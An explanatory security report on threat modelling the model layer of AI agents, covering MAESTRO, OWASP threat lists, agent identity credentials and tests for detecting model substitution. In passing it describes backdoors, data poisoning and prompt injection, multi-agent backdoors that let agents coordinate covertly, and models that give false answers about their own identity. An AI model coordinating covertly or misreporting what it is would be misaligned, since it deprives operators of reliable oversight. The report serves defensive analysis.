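# Threat modelling of the foundation-model layer in AI agents: model identity, version changes and provider dependence

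## What is the model layer of an agent, and how does a layered threat model examine it?

An AI agent is a system in which a foundation model uses tools to carry out a task. The foundation model (below, "the model") is a large pretrained model, usually a language model, that interprets inputs and chooses the agent's next step. The rest of the agent is more or less ordinary software, and security engineers have long practice in finding its weak points. The model is different because nobody can determine its behaviour by reading its code, and the organisation that runs the agent often does not hold the model. Instead, the organisation sends text to another company and acts on the text that comes back.

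Threat modelling means working out in advance what could go wrong with a system, and who or what could cause it. A layered threat model divides the system into layers and examines each one, then the connections between them. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes one such method for agents, called MAESTRO. The model layer is the lowest of MAESTRO's seven layers, layer 1, and covers foundation models.

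### One invoice, from inbox to bank

Suppose a company pays a few hundred suppliers and has built an agent to read their invoices and schedule the payments. The company is the operator, meaning the organisation that builds or runs the agent and answers for what it does. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompt, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. When an invoice arrives by email as a PDF, the harness extracts the text and assembles a request. The request contains the operator's standing instructions, the invoice text and descriptions of three tools. One looks up a purchase order, another fetches the supplier's record with its bank details, and the third schedules a payment. The request also includes the name of the model the operator wants.

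The request then leaves the company. In this example it goes to a gateway, an intermediary that lets the operator reach several model companies through one account. The gateway passes it to the provider, the company that serves the model to the operator and often also developed it. The provider's servers run the model on the text and return a tool call, a structured piece of text containing the name of the purchase-order tool and the order number from the invoice. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends it all back along the same route. A few rounds later, the model's response is a call to the payment tool with an amount, an account number and a date. The harness checks the amount against the operator's limit and, if it is low enough, instructs the bank to pay, using the agent's own credential.

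*SafeHarness* (2026), a paper on securing this surrounding software, defines an agent as a tuple $(M, T, E, H)$ of model, tools, execution environment and harness. At step $k$ of the loop, the harness gives the model a context $c_k$ and receives a response $r_k = M(c_k)$. If the response contains a tool call, the harness executes it and includes the result in the next context, $c_{k+1}$.

$M$ has no subscript, so the notation treats the model as the same at every step. This simplification is harmless when the weights sit on the operator's own machines. A hosted model, however, may change between the first lookup and the payment call, because each call uses whatever the provider is running at that moment. The harness has little evidence of which model that was beyond the name it sent and the response it received. *SafeHarness* also assumes an adversary who may compromise any external channel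 but cannot alter the model weights or the harness code. That assumption is sensible for a paper about harnesses, but it excludes tampering with the model.

The name in the request can specify either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, so an operator that requests the March snapshot should get the same weights in June. An alias, such as "our current standard model", is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. An operator that uses an alias accepts in advance that the provider will decide when and how the model changes.

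An agent may also have more than one model to name. The reference architecture in *Agentic AI* (2025), from the security non-profit OWASP, allows for one or more language models, local or remote. An invoice agent might use a small, cheap model to read the PDF and a larger one to decide what to do with the invoice. Each would have its own version history and possibly its own provider.

### Threat modelling from the beginning

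OWASP organises threat modelling around four questions: what the system is, what could go wrong with it, how to respond, and whether the response was good enough.

An asset is anything whose loss or corruption would cause harm. The invoice agent's assets include the money, the supplier records, the payment credential and the accuracy of the company's books. An adversary is somebody with a goal and a specific set of abilities. One adversary can only send an email to the accounts department, while another works at the gateway and can read or change every request. No design can withstand an adversary who can do everything, so the analyst has to write down what each adversary can do.

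A trust boundary is a line where data or control passes between parties that the analyst trusts to different degrees. The invoice agent has one at the inbox, since anybody can send an email, and others between the harness and the gateway, the gateway and the provider, and the harness and the bank. The model's response crosses two of these boundaries on its way back to the harness, which is easy to overlook because the response feels like the output of the operator's own system.

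An analyst ranks threats by likelihood and impact, which are estimates of how probable each threat is and how much harm it would do. Paying a duplicate invoice is a fairly common mistake, and the supplier will usually return the money. Paying a large invoice with a false account number is rarer, but the money may be gone for good. It is harder to put defensible figures on threats at the model layer.

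STRIDE, a classic method from Microsoft, sorts what can go wrong into six categories: spoofing (posing as somebody else), tampering (altering data or code), repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Most of them apply directly to the invoice agent. For example, a fraudster who writes in a supplier's name is spoofing, and an employee who edits the supplier record is tampering.

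Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point but finds it too narrow for agents. It has no category for adversarial machine learning (attacks on the way a model learns or responds) or for data poisoning, it is poorly suited to systems that act autonomously and change their behaviour, and it does not consider interactions between agents. He reaches much the same verdict on PASTA, LINDDUN, OCTAVE, Trike and VAST. OWASP is milder, saying that methods such as STRIDE and PASTA are rooted in traditional vulnerabilities and that practitioners must extend them or map them to AI. It describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but declines to adopt it, or any other methodology, for its own document. This is partly because a methodology can put off newcomers and partly because MAESTRO covers conventional machine-learning and application threats as well as agentic ones.

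### MAESTRO's layers and working steps

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. The table shows which part of the invoice agent belongs to each of its seven layers, and one threat that Huang lists for that layer.

| Layer | In the invoice agent | Example threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The model that reads the invoice and chooses the next step | A hidden trigger in the model |
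| 2. Data Operations | The searchable store of purchase orders, past invoices and payment policy | False documents in the store |
| 3. Agent Frameworks | The harness and the libraries it uses | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The servers and containers that run the harness | A compromised container image |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Test invoices, logs and the finance team's dashboard | False data that hides an incident |
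| 6. Security and Compliance | Permissions, payment limits, accounting rules, any AI tool that screens for fraud | Evasion of the screening tool |
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | Suppliers, the bank, other companies' agents | An impostor agent |

Layer 6 is vertical, meaning that it cuts across the other layers. The intermediary gateway does not clearly belong to any one layer. One analyst could treat it as infrastructure, another as part of the route to the model, and another as an outside service in the ecosystem. Such disagreements over placement are common.

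Huang describes layer 1 as the core AI model on which an agent is built. A later open playbook, which adapts MAESTRO for practitioners, defines the layer more broadly. Its chapter *MAESTRO Layers* includes the model's API, the inference endpoint (the address at which a server answers requests), the weights and the fine-tuning pipeline. It also has the analyst ask whether the model is managed or self-hosted, whether anyone can fine-tune it (train it further on new data), what guarantees exist about its alignment, and how much its outputs vary from run to run. The hosting question brings the provider into the analysis, but the playbook includes no follow-up question about which version the provider runs or who may change it.

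The method has six steps. First, the analyst decomposes the system. For the invoice agent, this means filling in the middle column of the table and recording what the agent can do and for what purpose. Second, the analyst goes through each layer's list of threats, keeping those that apply and adapting them to the system. The third step is to look for threats that run across layers. In Huang's example, an attacker uses a weakness in the container infrastructure (layer 4) to plant malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2), and the data then poisons the next model update (layer 1). For the invoice agent, this last stage is possible if the operator fine-tunes the model on its own ledger, but not if the model is a hosted one that never trains on the company's records. In the fourth and fifth steps, the analyst rates each threat's likelihood and impact, then plans mitigations for those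 that rank highest. The sixth step is to implement the mitigations and keep monitoring, revising the threat model as the system changes.

That last step matters more for layer 1 than it may appear to, because a hosted model can change without anyone at the company doing anything. With a library, the operator knows the date of a change because the operator installs the new release.

### The six threats at layer 1

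Huang lists six threats to the foundation model. The Cloud Security Alliance's worked example, *Threat Modeling OpenAI's Responses API with the MAESTRO Framework*, describes layer-1 threats as aimed at the model provider, in that case OpenAI. This describes the target of some of these attacks fairly well but is a poor guide to who is harmed, and the operator needs to know both.

Model stealing fits the description best. An attacker sends queries to the model's API and uses the answers to extract a copy for use elsewhere. The provider loses intellectual property or competitive advantage, and the operator shares the loss if it paid to fine-tune the copied model. A copy also helps the attacker understand how the original works and so how to get past it, though Huang mentions this only for AI security tools at layer 6. A fraudster with a good copy of the invoice model could presumably use it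 to rehearse getting past the original.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker determines whether a particular piece of data was in the model's training set. The attack usually harms a third party, the person or firm the data concerns. If the operator has fine-tuned its model on three years of invoices, a competitor who can establish that a supplier's invoice was among them learns that the operator buys from that supplier, and perhaps on what terms. The operator must then explain the breach of confidence to the supplier. If the operator uses an unmodified hosted model, the exposure lies mostly with the provider and the people whose data the provider collected.

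Reprogramming means repurposing the model for a malicious task its owner did not intend. This broad definition would cover an outsider who gets the invoice agent's model to write fraudulent letters to strangers. The strangers suffer the main harm, but the operator pays for the computing and may have to explain the traffic on its account, and the provider's service is used for a purpose the provider did not intend.

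The operator bears the main burden of the other three. Adversarial examples are inputs an attacker crafts to make the model predict wrongly or behave unexpectedly, such as an invoice whose layout leads the model to misread the total. The company may then pay the wrong sum or leave a genuine supplier unpaid, and the provider may never hear of it. Prompt injection, where the model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, is closely related and probably the more natural worry for an agent that reads strangers' documents. Huang does not name it among the six, but later describes it as the typical threat to a conversational agent without tight constraints.

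A backdoor is hidden behaviour in the model that appears only when a trigger is present, so the invoice model might handle every document correctly except those containing a certain phrase. Training-data poisoning is the injection of malicious data into the training set, which skews the model's behaviour and can introduce a backdoor. In both cases the attacker may attack the provider's model months before the operator signs a contract, but the operator loses money, and suppliers can lose too. The provider has a damaged product and, if the attack becomes public, its reputation suffers.

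### What the list leaves out

The list of six omits model substitution, in which somebody serves a different model or an altered copy under the requested name. An operator could therefore work through all six without considering whether the model that answered was the one it asked for. The list also omits version changes, as when a provider points an alias at a new snapshot, and withdrawal, where the provider retires the model or stops serving the operator.

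The other layers do not fill this gap. The impersonation threats at layer 7 concern agents. Huang mentions compromised pretrained models when he describes supply-chain gaps in older methods, but his example of a cross-layer supply-chain attack is a software library. Denial of service appears at several layers as an attack on infrastructure, data systems or frameworks. Huang treats model updates as something an attacker might poison and, it seems, as part of the remedy, since his principles include them among the ways to keep pace with new threats. He does not list genuine updates that break the agent as a threat.

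This is partly because the six are all attacks, while version change and withdrawal need no adversary. For example, a provider may replace an old model with a better one, and the next morning an invoice agent starts reading dates in the American order. Substitution can be an attack, but a gateway that quietly routes requests to a cheaper model is closer to dubious commercial practice. The older method, STRIDE, handles substitution better. Its spoofing category covers posing under another's name, so an analyst who applied it to the connection between harness and provider would have a good chance of finding substitution.

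In MAESTRO's second step, the analyst tailors the threat lists to the system, so an operator can add the missing threats. The gap is more in the checklist than in the method, but it still matters because people under time pressure work from the checklist.

OWASP's own taxonomy of agentic threats came out in the same month as MAESTRO and numbers fifteen, T1 to T15. The playbook's chapter *Threat Taxonomy* gives them in full, and they sort roughly by what goes wrong:

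- **What the agent remembers and hears:** memory poisoning (T1) and poisoned communication between agents (T12).
- **What the agent can do:** tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4) and unexpected code execution (T11).
- **How it reasons:** cascading hallucinations (T5), manipulation of its goals (T6), and misaligned or deceptive behaviour (T7).
- **Who acted:** untraceable actions (T8), identity spoofing (T9) and rogue agents (T13).
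- **The people around it:** overwhelmed human reviewers (T10), people who exploit the agents (T14), and manipulation of people who trust them too much (T15).

The definition of identity spoofing covers the impersonation of agents or users, but not of models. *MAESTRO Layers* assigns only two of the fifteen threats to layer 1 as primary threats: T7, and T1 if the agent's memory feeds into training.

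OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies this taxonomy to systems of several agents. One of its cases resembles the invoice agent. In the version given in the playbook's *Case Studies*, an agent processes employees' expense claims and looks up company policy through a document search, and a human reviews the claims at the end. The layer-1 finding is what the playbook calls T16, Model Inconsistency. The model's outputs vary from run to run, so it may approve a receipt once and flag the same receipt the next time. The case study also describes a chain across three layers as the most dangerous pattern. The model invents a rule, the document search returns a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves the claim.

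T16 is the closest this material comes to addressing version change, and it could do some harm as well as good. To the finance department, a model that varies at random looks the same as one that somebody has replaced, because in both cases the same invoice gets a different answer. An analyst who has already recorded "model inconsistency" as a known property of language models can use it to explain both, and so has less reason to check whether the model has been replaced.

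Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) looked for gaps in the guide a few months after its release. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, they tabulate seventeen threat classes and judge that the guide omits ten and partly covers seven. Most concern what agents do to each other, such as a planning agent overriding a checking agent's objections, or a task whose definition drifts as it passes down a chain of agents. The entry closest to layer 1 is the multi-agent backdoor, a hidden capability in a model's weights that lets agents built on copies of the same model coordinate covertly. Their additions also omit substitution, version change and provider withdrawal. Because they focused on multi-agent security, this is weak evidence about what the guide contains on those three subjects, but it shows that a careful search for gaps can miss them.

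The playbook also adds its own numbered threats, up to T47, which *Threat Taxonomy* labels as local to the project and not part of OWASP's official list. It then adds twelve "blindspot vectors" that its compilers thought nobody had covered adequately. Five of the twelve touch layer 1. They include flooding the model's context so that legitimate instructions lose their effect, running up the operator's bill with expensive requests, and steering the model through its intermediate reasoning. None of the five concerns which model is running. One of the other seven is the "rug pull", in which an outside tool server changes a tool's description after the operator has approved it, exploiting the gap between approval and use. The version problem is the same, with a model in place of the tool, but the playbook assigns the rug pull to layers 3 and 7 and does not apply it to models.

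Revisions since then have been light. When OWASP (2025) launched its Top 10 for agentic applications in December, it described the accompanying version 1.1 of the threat taxonomy as a minor update. That version's reference threat model adds no new supply-chain threat, which might have covered a substituted model. OWASP explains that an entry in its older list for language-model applications (LLM03:2025) already covers the supply chain. The playbook's *Changelog* (2026), dated 13 February, lists version 1.0 of the multi-agent guide and the February 2025 text of MAESTRO as current. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026), from two days earlier, still uses the same seven layers.

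Papers outside these frameworks have begun to cover the missing threats individually. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a risk-assessment framework, lists model replacement under model tampering, alongside access to model files and the absence of integrity checks. That category fits an intruder on the machine that holds the model better than a gateway that switches models to save money. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an "LLM Version Change Problem", in which traditional change control misses a provider's release because it is not a change event inside the operator's organisation. Withdrawal of a model has received less coverage. The closest example is *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security firm Bishop Fox, which applies MAESTRO to a flight-booking agent and lists, at layer 1, a shortage of computing capacity that leaves the agent unable to meet demand. Such a shortage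 may be temporary, but an operator whose provider has retired the model has to find another one and check that the agent still behaves correctly with it, for example by paying the right people.

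## What does an agent's identity say about the model behind it?

When the invoice agent tells the bank to pay a supplier, the bank checks a credential but cannot see the model that chose the supplier. People who discuss agent identity often confuse three things that are separate here.

The agent's credential is the key, token or certificate that the harness presents to the bank to show that a known agent is calling and has permission to pay. The credential and the record behind it make up the agent's identity. The model's identity is the set of weights that produced the tool call, together with their serving configuration. The model's self-report is its answer when asked which model it is. That answer is generated like any other output and is sometimes false. A company could easily have a valid credential and a wrong self-report, and not know which model it is paying for.

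The term "identity context" has no standard meaning. Here it means the recorded facts that tie an agent's identity to the model, version and provider behind it. Two documents use "context" in different ways, and neither usage would lead anyone to record the model. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, ask whether permissions can change when an agent's context changes, such as when it gains new tools. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, uses a context identifier to label a conversation or task.

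### What common credentials prove

The simplest credential is an API key, a secret string that the agent sends with each request. It proves that the sender has the string. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on the basics of agent identity, warns that anyone who obtains a key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

An OAuth token is more informative. For example, the finance director logs in to an authorisation server and approves the agent's request to schedule payments. The server issues a token that lists the permissions, the service that should accept it and the time it expires. The bank checks the server's signature and these limits before it acts. A well-designed token also names both the person who delegated the authority and the agent using it. This is less common than it should be. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a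 white paper for the OpenID Foundation (the standards body behind a widely used login protocol), South reports that services often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them. At best, the token proves that the authorisation server granted certain rights to a certain agent, but it does not identify the model behind that agent.

A workload certificate identifies a running piece of software. Under SPIFFE, a widely deployed framework for these certificates, a component on the host collects facts about the software, such as where it is running and which platform account it uses, and sends them to an issuer. If the facts match the issuer's criteria, the issuer binds the software to an identifier and gives it a short-lived certificate. The software can then prove that it holds the matching private key each time it connects to the bank.

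An agent's identity is good evidence about the harness but no evidence about a hosted model, which runs on somebody else's machines. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model, and its diagram shows the model separately. The agent authenticates itself to the model's server as it would to any other service. If the server presents a certificate in return, the harness can confirm that it has reached the provider, or perhaps only the gateway, but not which weights the server is running. If an operator hosts the model itself, its issuer could also check the weights file. The draft permits such software measurements but does not require them.

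Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials are usually used together. A DID points to a document that contains a public key, and the agent proves that it controls the DID by signing with the private key. A verifiable credential is an issuer's signed statement about the holder, for example that this agent may approve invoices. The verifier checks the signature and whether the issuer has since revoked the statement. A credential can include almost any claim, including one about the model. The credential proves that the issuer made the claim on a certain date, which may have been some time ago.

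So none of these credentials binds the model by default. An issuer can add the model's name to a token or certificate, or attest to it in a verifiable credential, but the binding is only as reliable as the issuer's knowledge of which model the agent uses. For a hosted model, the issuer may well get that information from the operator's own configuration file.

### The same certificate with a different model

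Suppose that on Monday, after a month of tests, a company's finance director approves an invoice agent to make payments up to a fixed limit. On Tuesday night the provider points the model's alias at a new snapshot. On Wednesday morning the agent's certificate expires, as it does every hour, and the harness requests another. The issuer checks the host, the container image and the platform account, finds them unchanged and issues the certificate. The bank sees the usual identifier and a valid key. The OAuth token still permits payments, and the log shows one agent running continuously since Monday. Every check has worked as designed, but none has detected that a model nobody at the company has tested is now deciding where payments go.

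The continuity is deliberate. Kasselman and colleagues want the identifier to stay stable for the lifetime of the workload identity, because authorisation decisions and audit records rely on it. They also want short-lived certificates, but those protect against stolen keys, and no key has been stolen in this case.

Whether the issuer can detect the replacement depends on how it happened. If an employee edits the model name in the harness's configuration, and the company measures that file at start-up, the issuer can notice the change and withhold the certificate. But measuring the company's own machines will not reveal that the provider has moved an alias or that a gateway has rerouted requests. To detect those changes, the operator needs evidence about the other end of the connection, such as tests of the model's answers or hardware attestation of the server.

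### Huang's identity framework and the impostor

Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) published *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* three months after Huang's MAESTRO. They argue that login protocols built for people and fixed programs work poorly for agents that exist for minutes, create other agents and work across company boundaries. "Zero trust" means that a service verifies every request, including those from inside the network.

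Their agent ID rests on a DID and contains a good deal more than a name:

- the agent's creator and owner, with creation and expiry dates and its current status
- a cryptographic hash of the model's core parameters, with the software version
- the tasks within its scope and the tools it may use
- claims about its security and regulatory compliance

Verifiable credentials add an agent's role, capabilities, reputation and parentage (which agent created it) to its identity. When registering in a directory, an agent could also present an optional credential for its base model, covering training data, bias tests and safety evaluations.

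The hash comes closer than anything else in these proposals to linking agent identity to model identity. It is a short fingerprint computed from the model's parameters, and changing any parameter changes the fingerprint. The operator of a hosted model does not have the parameters, so the provider would have to publish the hash. The record would then show which weights the provider had named, without establishing that those weights produced a given answer.

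Somebody also has to check the model hash. The paper's sample access policy for an agent querying sales figures checks the agent's role, certified capability, compliance certificate, permitted tools and requested table, but not the model hash. An agent with a new model and its old credentials would therefore pass.

It is not entirely clear whether an agent remains the same agent when its model changes. Huang and colleagues let a long-lived agent keep its decentralised identifier (DID) through restarts as long as its core attributes and memory persist, and they list model information among the core attributes. On a strict reading, a new model ends the old identity. But they also expect models to be updated during an agent's life, so they probably intend the operator to amend the record and keep the DID.

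The group then applies MAESTRO to its own framework. At layer 1, it names the threat of "model-based identity theft", in which an attacker uses a model to study how a legitimate agent writes, behaves and makes decisions, then builds an imitation that other systems or people mistake for the original. The group proposes cryptographic DIDs and verifiable credentials as the mitigation.

For the invoice agent, the attacker might be a fraudster who has collected a year of its messages to suppliers and uses them to imitate it in messages to the bank. If the bank requires a signature, the imitation fails however good its style is, because the fraudster does not have the key. This mitigation does not protect a supplier's clerk who recognises the tone of an email and never checks the signature. It is also weaker if the fraudster has stolen the key. The framework then relies on monitoring, which lowers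 the agent's trust score when it detects unusual behaviour, but a good imitation would behave much as the agent normally does.

If the model behind the invoice agent is replaced, the agent's key is still genuine but its behaviour may change. The signature check correctly passes because the key belongs to the invoice agent. Monitoring might catch the change if the new model's behaviour differs enough from the old pattern. Cryptographic credentials therefore expose an impostor that lacks the key, but not a change of model behind a valid key.

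This also makes the threat an odd choice for layer 1. The attacker uses a model, but the target is the agent's identity, and the group lists agent impersonation again at layer 7 with much the same remedy. The model behind the legitimate agent has no entry of its own. The analysis gives each threat about a line, with its mitigation in brackets, and includes no measurements.

### Who records the model, and who vouches for it

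Huang and some of the same colleagues proposed a directory for agents in the same month, in *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025). An agent's name in the directory consists of its communication protocol, ID, capability, provider, version and an extension for deployment details. A registration authority checks the applicant, including the legal entity behind it, and a certificate authority then issues a certificate. The applicant goes through the check again at renewal, and the authorities can revoke the certificate if, for example, somebody steals the key.

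The registration has no field for the model, although a registrant could put one in the open-ended section for protocol-specific data. The agent's name contains a provider and a version, which a reader could mistake for the model's. The provider is the company that offers the agent, and the version is the agent's own, so a translation agent could change models and remain version 2.1. The two authorities vouch for who registered the agent and which key belongs to it.

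Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal does require an agent's token to include the model, along with the provider and an identifier for the running instance. It extends OpenID Connect, the login protocol built on OAuth, and only recommends including the model version. His example values for the model are "gpt-4" and "claude-3-opus", which identify a model or family rather than a dated snapshot, so a token could meet the requirement and remain just as valid after the snapshot changes. He defines the provider to include any organisation that creates, trains, deploys or hosts the agent infrastructure, which for the invoice agent could be either the operator or the company serving the model.

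The authorisation server vouches for these claims by signing them. An agent's registration lists the models it supports, and the server can request attestation evidence, but attestation too is only recommended. Without it, the signed claims rely on information from the agent's developer. The specification is one author's proposal, not an adopted standard, despite the "1.0" in its title.

The OpenID Foundation's white paper nevertheless cites it with approval. South writes that an agent's identity must include its underlying model, version and capabilities if services are to base access on risk. He expects that companies, at least for now, will most likely use an ordinary service account whose token carries such extra fields. The OpenID Foundation (2026) drew on the white paper for some of its answers to a NIST request for information in March.

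NIST has so far mostly asked questions about agent identity. Booth and colleagues ask which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether the metadata should be fixed or vary with the task, and whether to tie identity to particular hardware or software. They do not propose a field for the model. Their paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page from NIST's NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the paper as soliciting comments. The blog post that followed the consultation calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates them, but does not call for a link to the model.

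An informational IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues, with a stated expiry date of 1 October 2026, requires one identifier per agent and allows credentials to carry extra attributes, so a company could name the model in them. Other IETF drafts propose whole registries. In *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), registrars verify an agent's hardware attestation before they issue its tokens, and agents without such hardware start at a lower tier of trust. Again, if the model is hosted, the attestation would cover the agent's machine and not the one running the model. *OpenA2A AIP* (2026) would record every credential in an append-only public log, which makes entries harder to backdate but doesn't ensure that they are true. These are individual submissions, and it is too early to say which, if any, companies will adopt.

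*Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, from the consultancy Infosys, proposes the most complete record. It recommends linking each issued identity to a registry entry with the model version, system prompt version, policy version and list of tools. A person, typically the application's owner, approves the entry, and an attestation service checks the running workload against it before issuing an identity.

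| Scheme | Model and version | Provider | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload credentials (Kasselman and colleagues) | Optional attributes | Optional attribute | Issuer, after attesting the workload |
| Identity framework (Huang and colleagues) | Hash of model parameters; optional base-model credential | Agent's creator and owner | Issuer of each credential |
| Agent Name Service (Huang and colleagues) | No model; agent's own version | Agent's provider | Registration and certificate authorities |
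| OIDC-A (Nagabhushanaradhya) | Model required, version recommended | Required, loosely defined | Authorisation server |
| Company registry (Infosys) | Model version | Not among the fields above | Application owner, with attestation of the workload |

### What a useful record would contain

An operator can fill the gaps in its own registry without waiting for a standard. The record below, for the invoice agent, lists the model the operator requested separately from the model the provider served. None of the schemes above clearly separates the two.

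| Field | Example entry | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, instance and owner | Invoice agent, instance 14, head of accounts | Operator |
| Role of each model | One reads the PDFs, another decides on payment | Operator |
| Model requested | Full name of the March snapshot, or the alias if the operator uses one | Operator |
| Model served | Snapshot the provider states it ran; hash if available | Provider, or attestation |
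| Provider and route | Serving company, gateway, any permitted fallback | Operator for the contract, gateway for the actual route |
| Harness settings | Versions of the prompt, tool list and payment policy | Operator |
| Basis for approval | Tests passed on 3 June, and the permissions granted as a result | Whoever ran the tests and whoever approved |
| Validity | Until 1 September, or until an entry above changes | Whoever approved |

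People are likely to leave out the right-hand column. Without it, a model name copied from a configuration file looks the same as one somebody has verified. An entry marked "unknown" is also useful, since it shows an investigator where the evidence ends.

Most of this should stay inside the company. Nagabhushanaradhya warns that identity claims can let separate services track an agent, and that attestation evidence may reveal details of its infrastructure. A fraudster who knows the exact snapshot also knows which model to practise attacks on. The bank needs to know that the payment permission is current, but it probably doesn't need the snapshot's name. A short-lived token can show that the permission is current if the company's authorisation server issues one only while the record is valid.

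### Should a new model mean a new authorisation?

The finance director approved payments based on tests of a particular model. If the model changes, the approval loses part of its basis, even if the new model is better on average. Re-authorisation means that the operator grants the agent's permissions again on fresh evidence. The old permissions lapse and the record gets a new version. The agent can keep its identifier, so the bank has nothing to update and the logs stay continuous.

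Most of the mechanisms for this already exist. Huang and colleagues describe credentials that last fifteen minutes and cover a single job, and a payment agent whose trust score falls after some odd behaviour, so that the payment gateway requires extra approval or limits it to small transactions. An operator could instead apply such restrictions when the agent's model changes. The invoice agent would still read invoices and draft payments, but a person would release anything above a small sum until the new model had passed the tests.

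The main burden of re-authorisation is the time it takes people. If a company has 40 agents with two models each, and each model changes four times a year, it faces 320 re-authorisations a year, more than one every working day. NIST warns that when agents ask for approval too often, people start to click "allow" without reading, and reviewers here are likely to do the same. Such a review is arguably worse than none, because it records an approval that nobody really gave. Work may also stop if a provider withdraws a model at short notice while its replacement is still waiting for approval, leaving suppliers unpaid.

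The risk of changing the model depends largely on how far each permission relies on the model's judgement. Looking up a purchase order does little harm whichever model does it. The harness enforces the payment limit whichever model is used, but a model that misreads account numbers can still send the full amount to the wrong account many times. Accepting a supplier's new bank details relies almost entirely on the model unless somebody telephones the supplier. It therefore seems sensible to re-authorise each permission separately rather than the agent as a whole. Read-only tools would need no re-authorisation, routine payments would need an automatic test run, and permissions where the model's judgement is the main safeguard would need a named person's approval. Agents that share a model and a task can share a test run, which reduces the 320 considerably. The operator can also test and approve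 a fallback model in advance, so that payments continue if the original model is withdrawn.

Something has to trigger this review. An operator that requests a snapshot can finish the review before switching to the next one. With an alias, the review can start only after somebody notices the change, and if a gateway swaps models without announcing it, the review may never start.

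## How can an operator check which model is answering?

In model substitution, a different model or an altered copy answers under the requested name. The operator often has only the returned text as evidence of which model answered.

The usual motive for substituting a model is money. Large models need a lot of expensive hardware, so a provider that charges for a model with 405 billion parameters but runs one with 70 billion keeps the difference in running costs. Some resellers charge for a famous model but serve one that anybody can download free. A less drastic way to save is quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 16, so that the model uses less memory and often runs faster. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may also substitute models to balance load, sending some requests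 to a variant with spare capacity when the requested model is busy. Substitution can also be a mistake. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, cite a bug report about a server that ignored the requested model name whenever it had only one model running.

### What counts as the same model?

Cai and colleagues treat the question as a statistical test. A model does not have one fixed answer to a prompt $x$. It has a probability distribution over possible answers $y$. Call this distribution $P_{spec}(y|x)$ for the model the operator specified and $P_{actual}(y|x)$ for whatever the provider runs. The null hypothesis, which the test keeps unless the evidence goes against it, is that the provider is honest:

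$$H_0: P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{spec}(y|x) \quad \text{for all } x \sim \pi(x)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the mix of prompts that the user sends. The alternative hypothesis is that the two distributions differ for some of those prompts. A test can flag an honest provider (a false alarm) or pass a dishonest one (a miss). Its power is the probability that it detects a real substitution. Most of these tests allow a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a test with a power of 5% is useless because it flags dishonest providers no more often than honest ones.

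A provider need not substitute every request. If it substitutes a share $\varepsilon$ at random, the operator sees a mixture:

$$P_{mixed}(y|x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{spec}(y|x) + \varepsilon\,P_{alt}(y|x)$$

As $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, the mixture gets closer to the honest distribution, so the test needs more answers. A provider can also learn to recognise test prompts, such as questions from a public benchmark, and send only those to the genuine model.

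A test that strictly required identical behaviour would flag almost every provider. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared companies that serve the same open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) through OpenRouter, a large gateway. Their test, IRIS, could tell 14 of 15 pairs of providers apart, which they attribute to quantisation and differences in low-level computing code.

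Someone has to decide which differences matter, and researchers disagree. Cai and colleagues count a quantised copy as a substitute, while two of the 2026 papers discussed below treat it as the same model in a different deployment. An operator that ran its acceptance tests through the provider it now uses has probably already tested the quantised copy, if there is one, and mainly needs to know when something changes. An operator that tested the original weights on its own machines and then moved to a hosted service has more reason to care about numerical precision.

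### Asking the model, and studying its style

The easiest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put such questions 500 times each to four open-weight models and to their 8-bit copies. The models named their family and developer, but when asked about their size or precision, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time and otherwise refused or made up an answer. The researchers then gave three of the models a hidden instruction saying that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. Identification became much less accurate, although a model occasionally contradicted the instruction. Asking may catch a careless reseller, but a reply with the expected name is very weak evidence that the operator is getting the right model.

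Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, are better at detecting crude substitution. On one general-knowledge benchmark, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2%, its quantised 8-bit copy 77.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version 62.8%. A benchmark could therefore detect the smaller model but hardly the quantised copy. Running one also takes many requests, and a provider can easily recognise the questions.

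A text classifier can learn to tell two models apart from labelled samples of their writing. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, classifiers were right about 98% of the time for unrelated models and about 80% for larger and smaller models in one series. Cai and colleagues tested whether classifiers could also tell four models from their quantised copies, which were in two 8-bit formats. They used four kinds of classifier and 10,000 training texts from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about what guessing would achieve (50%).

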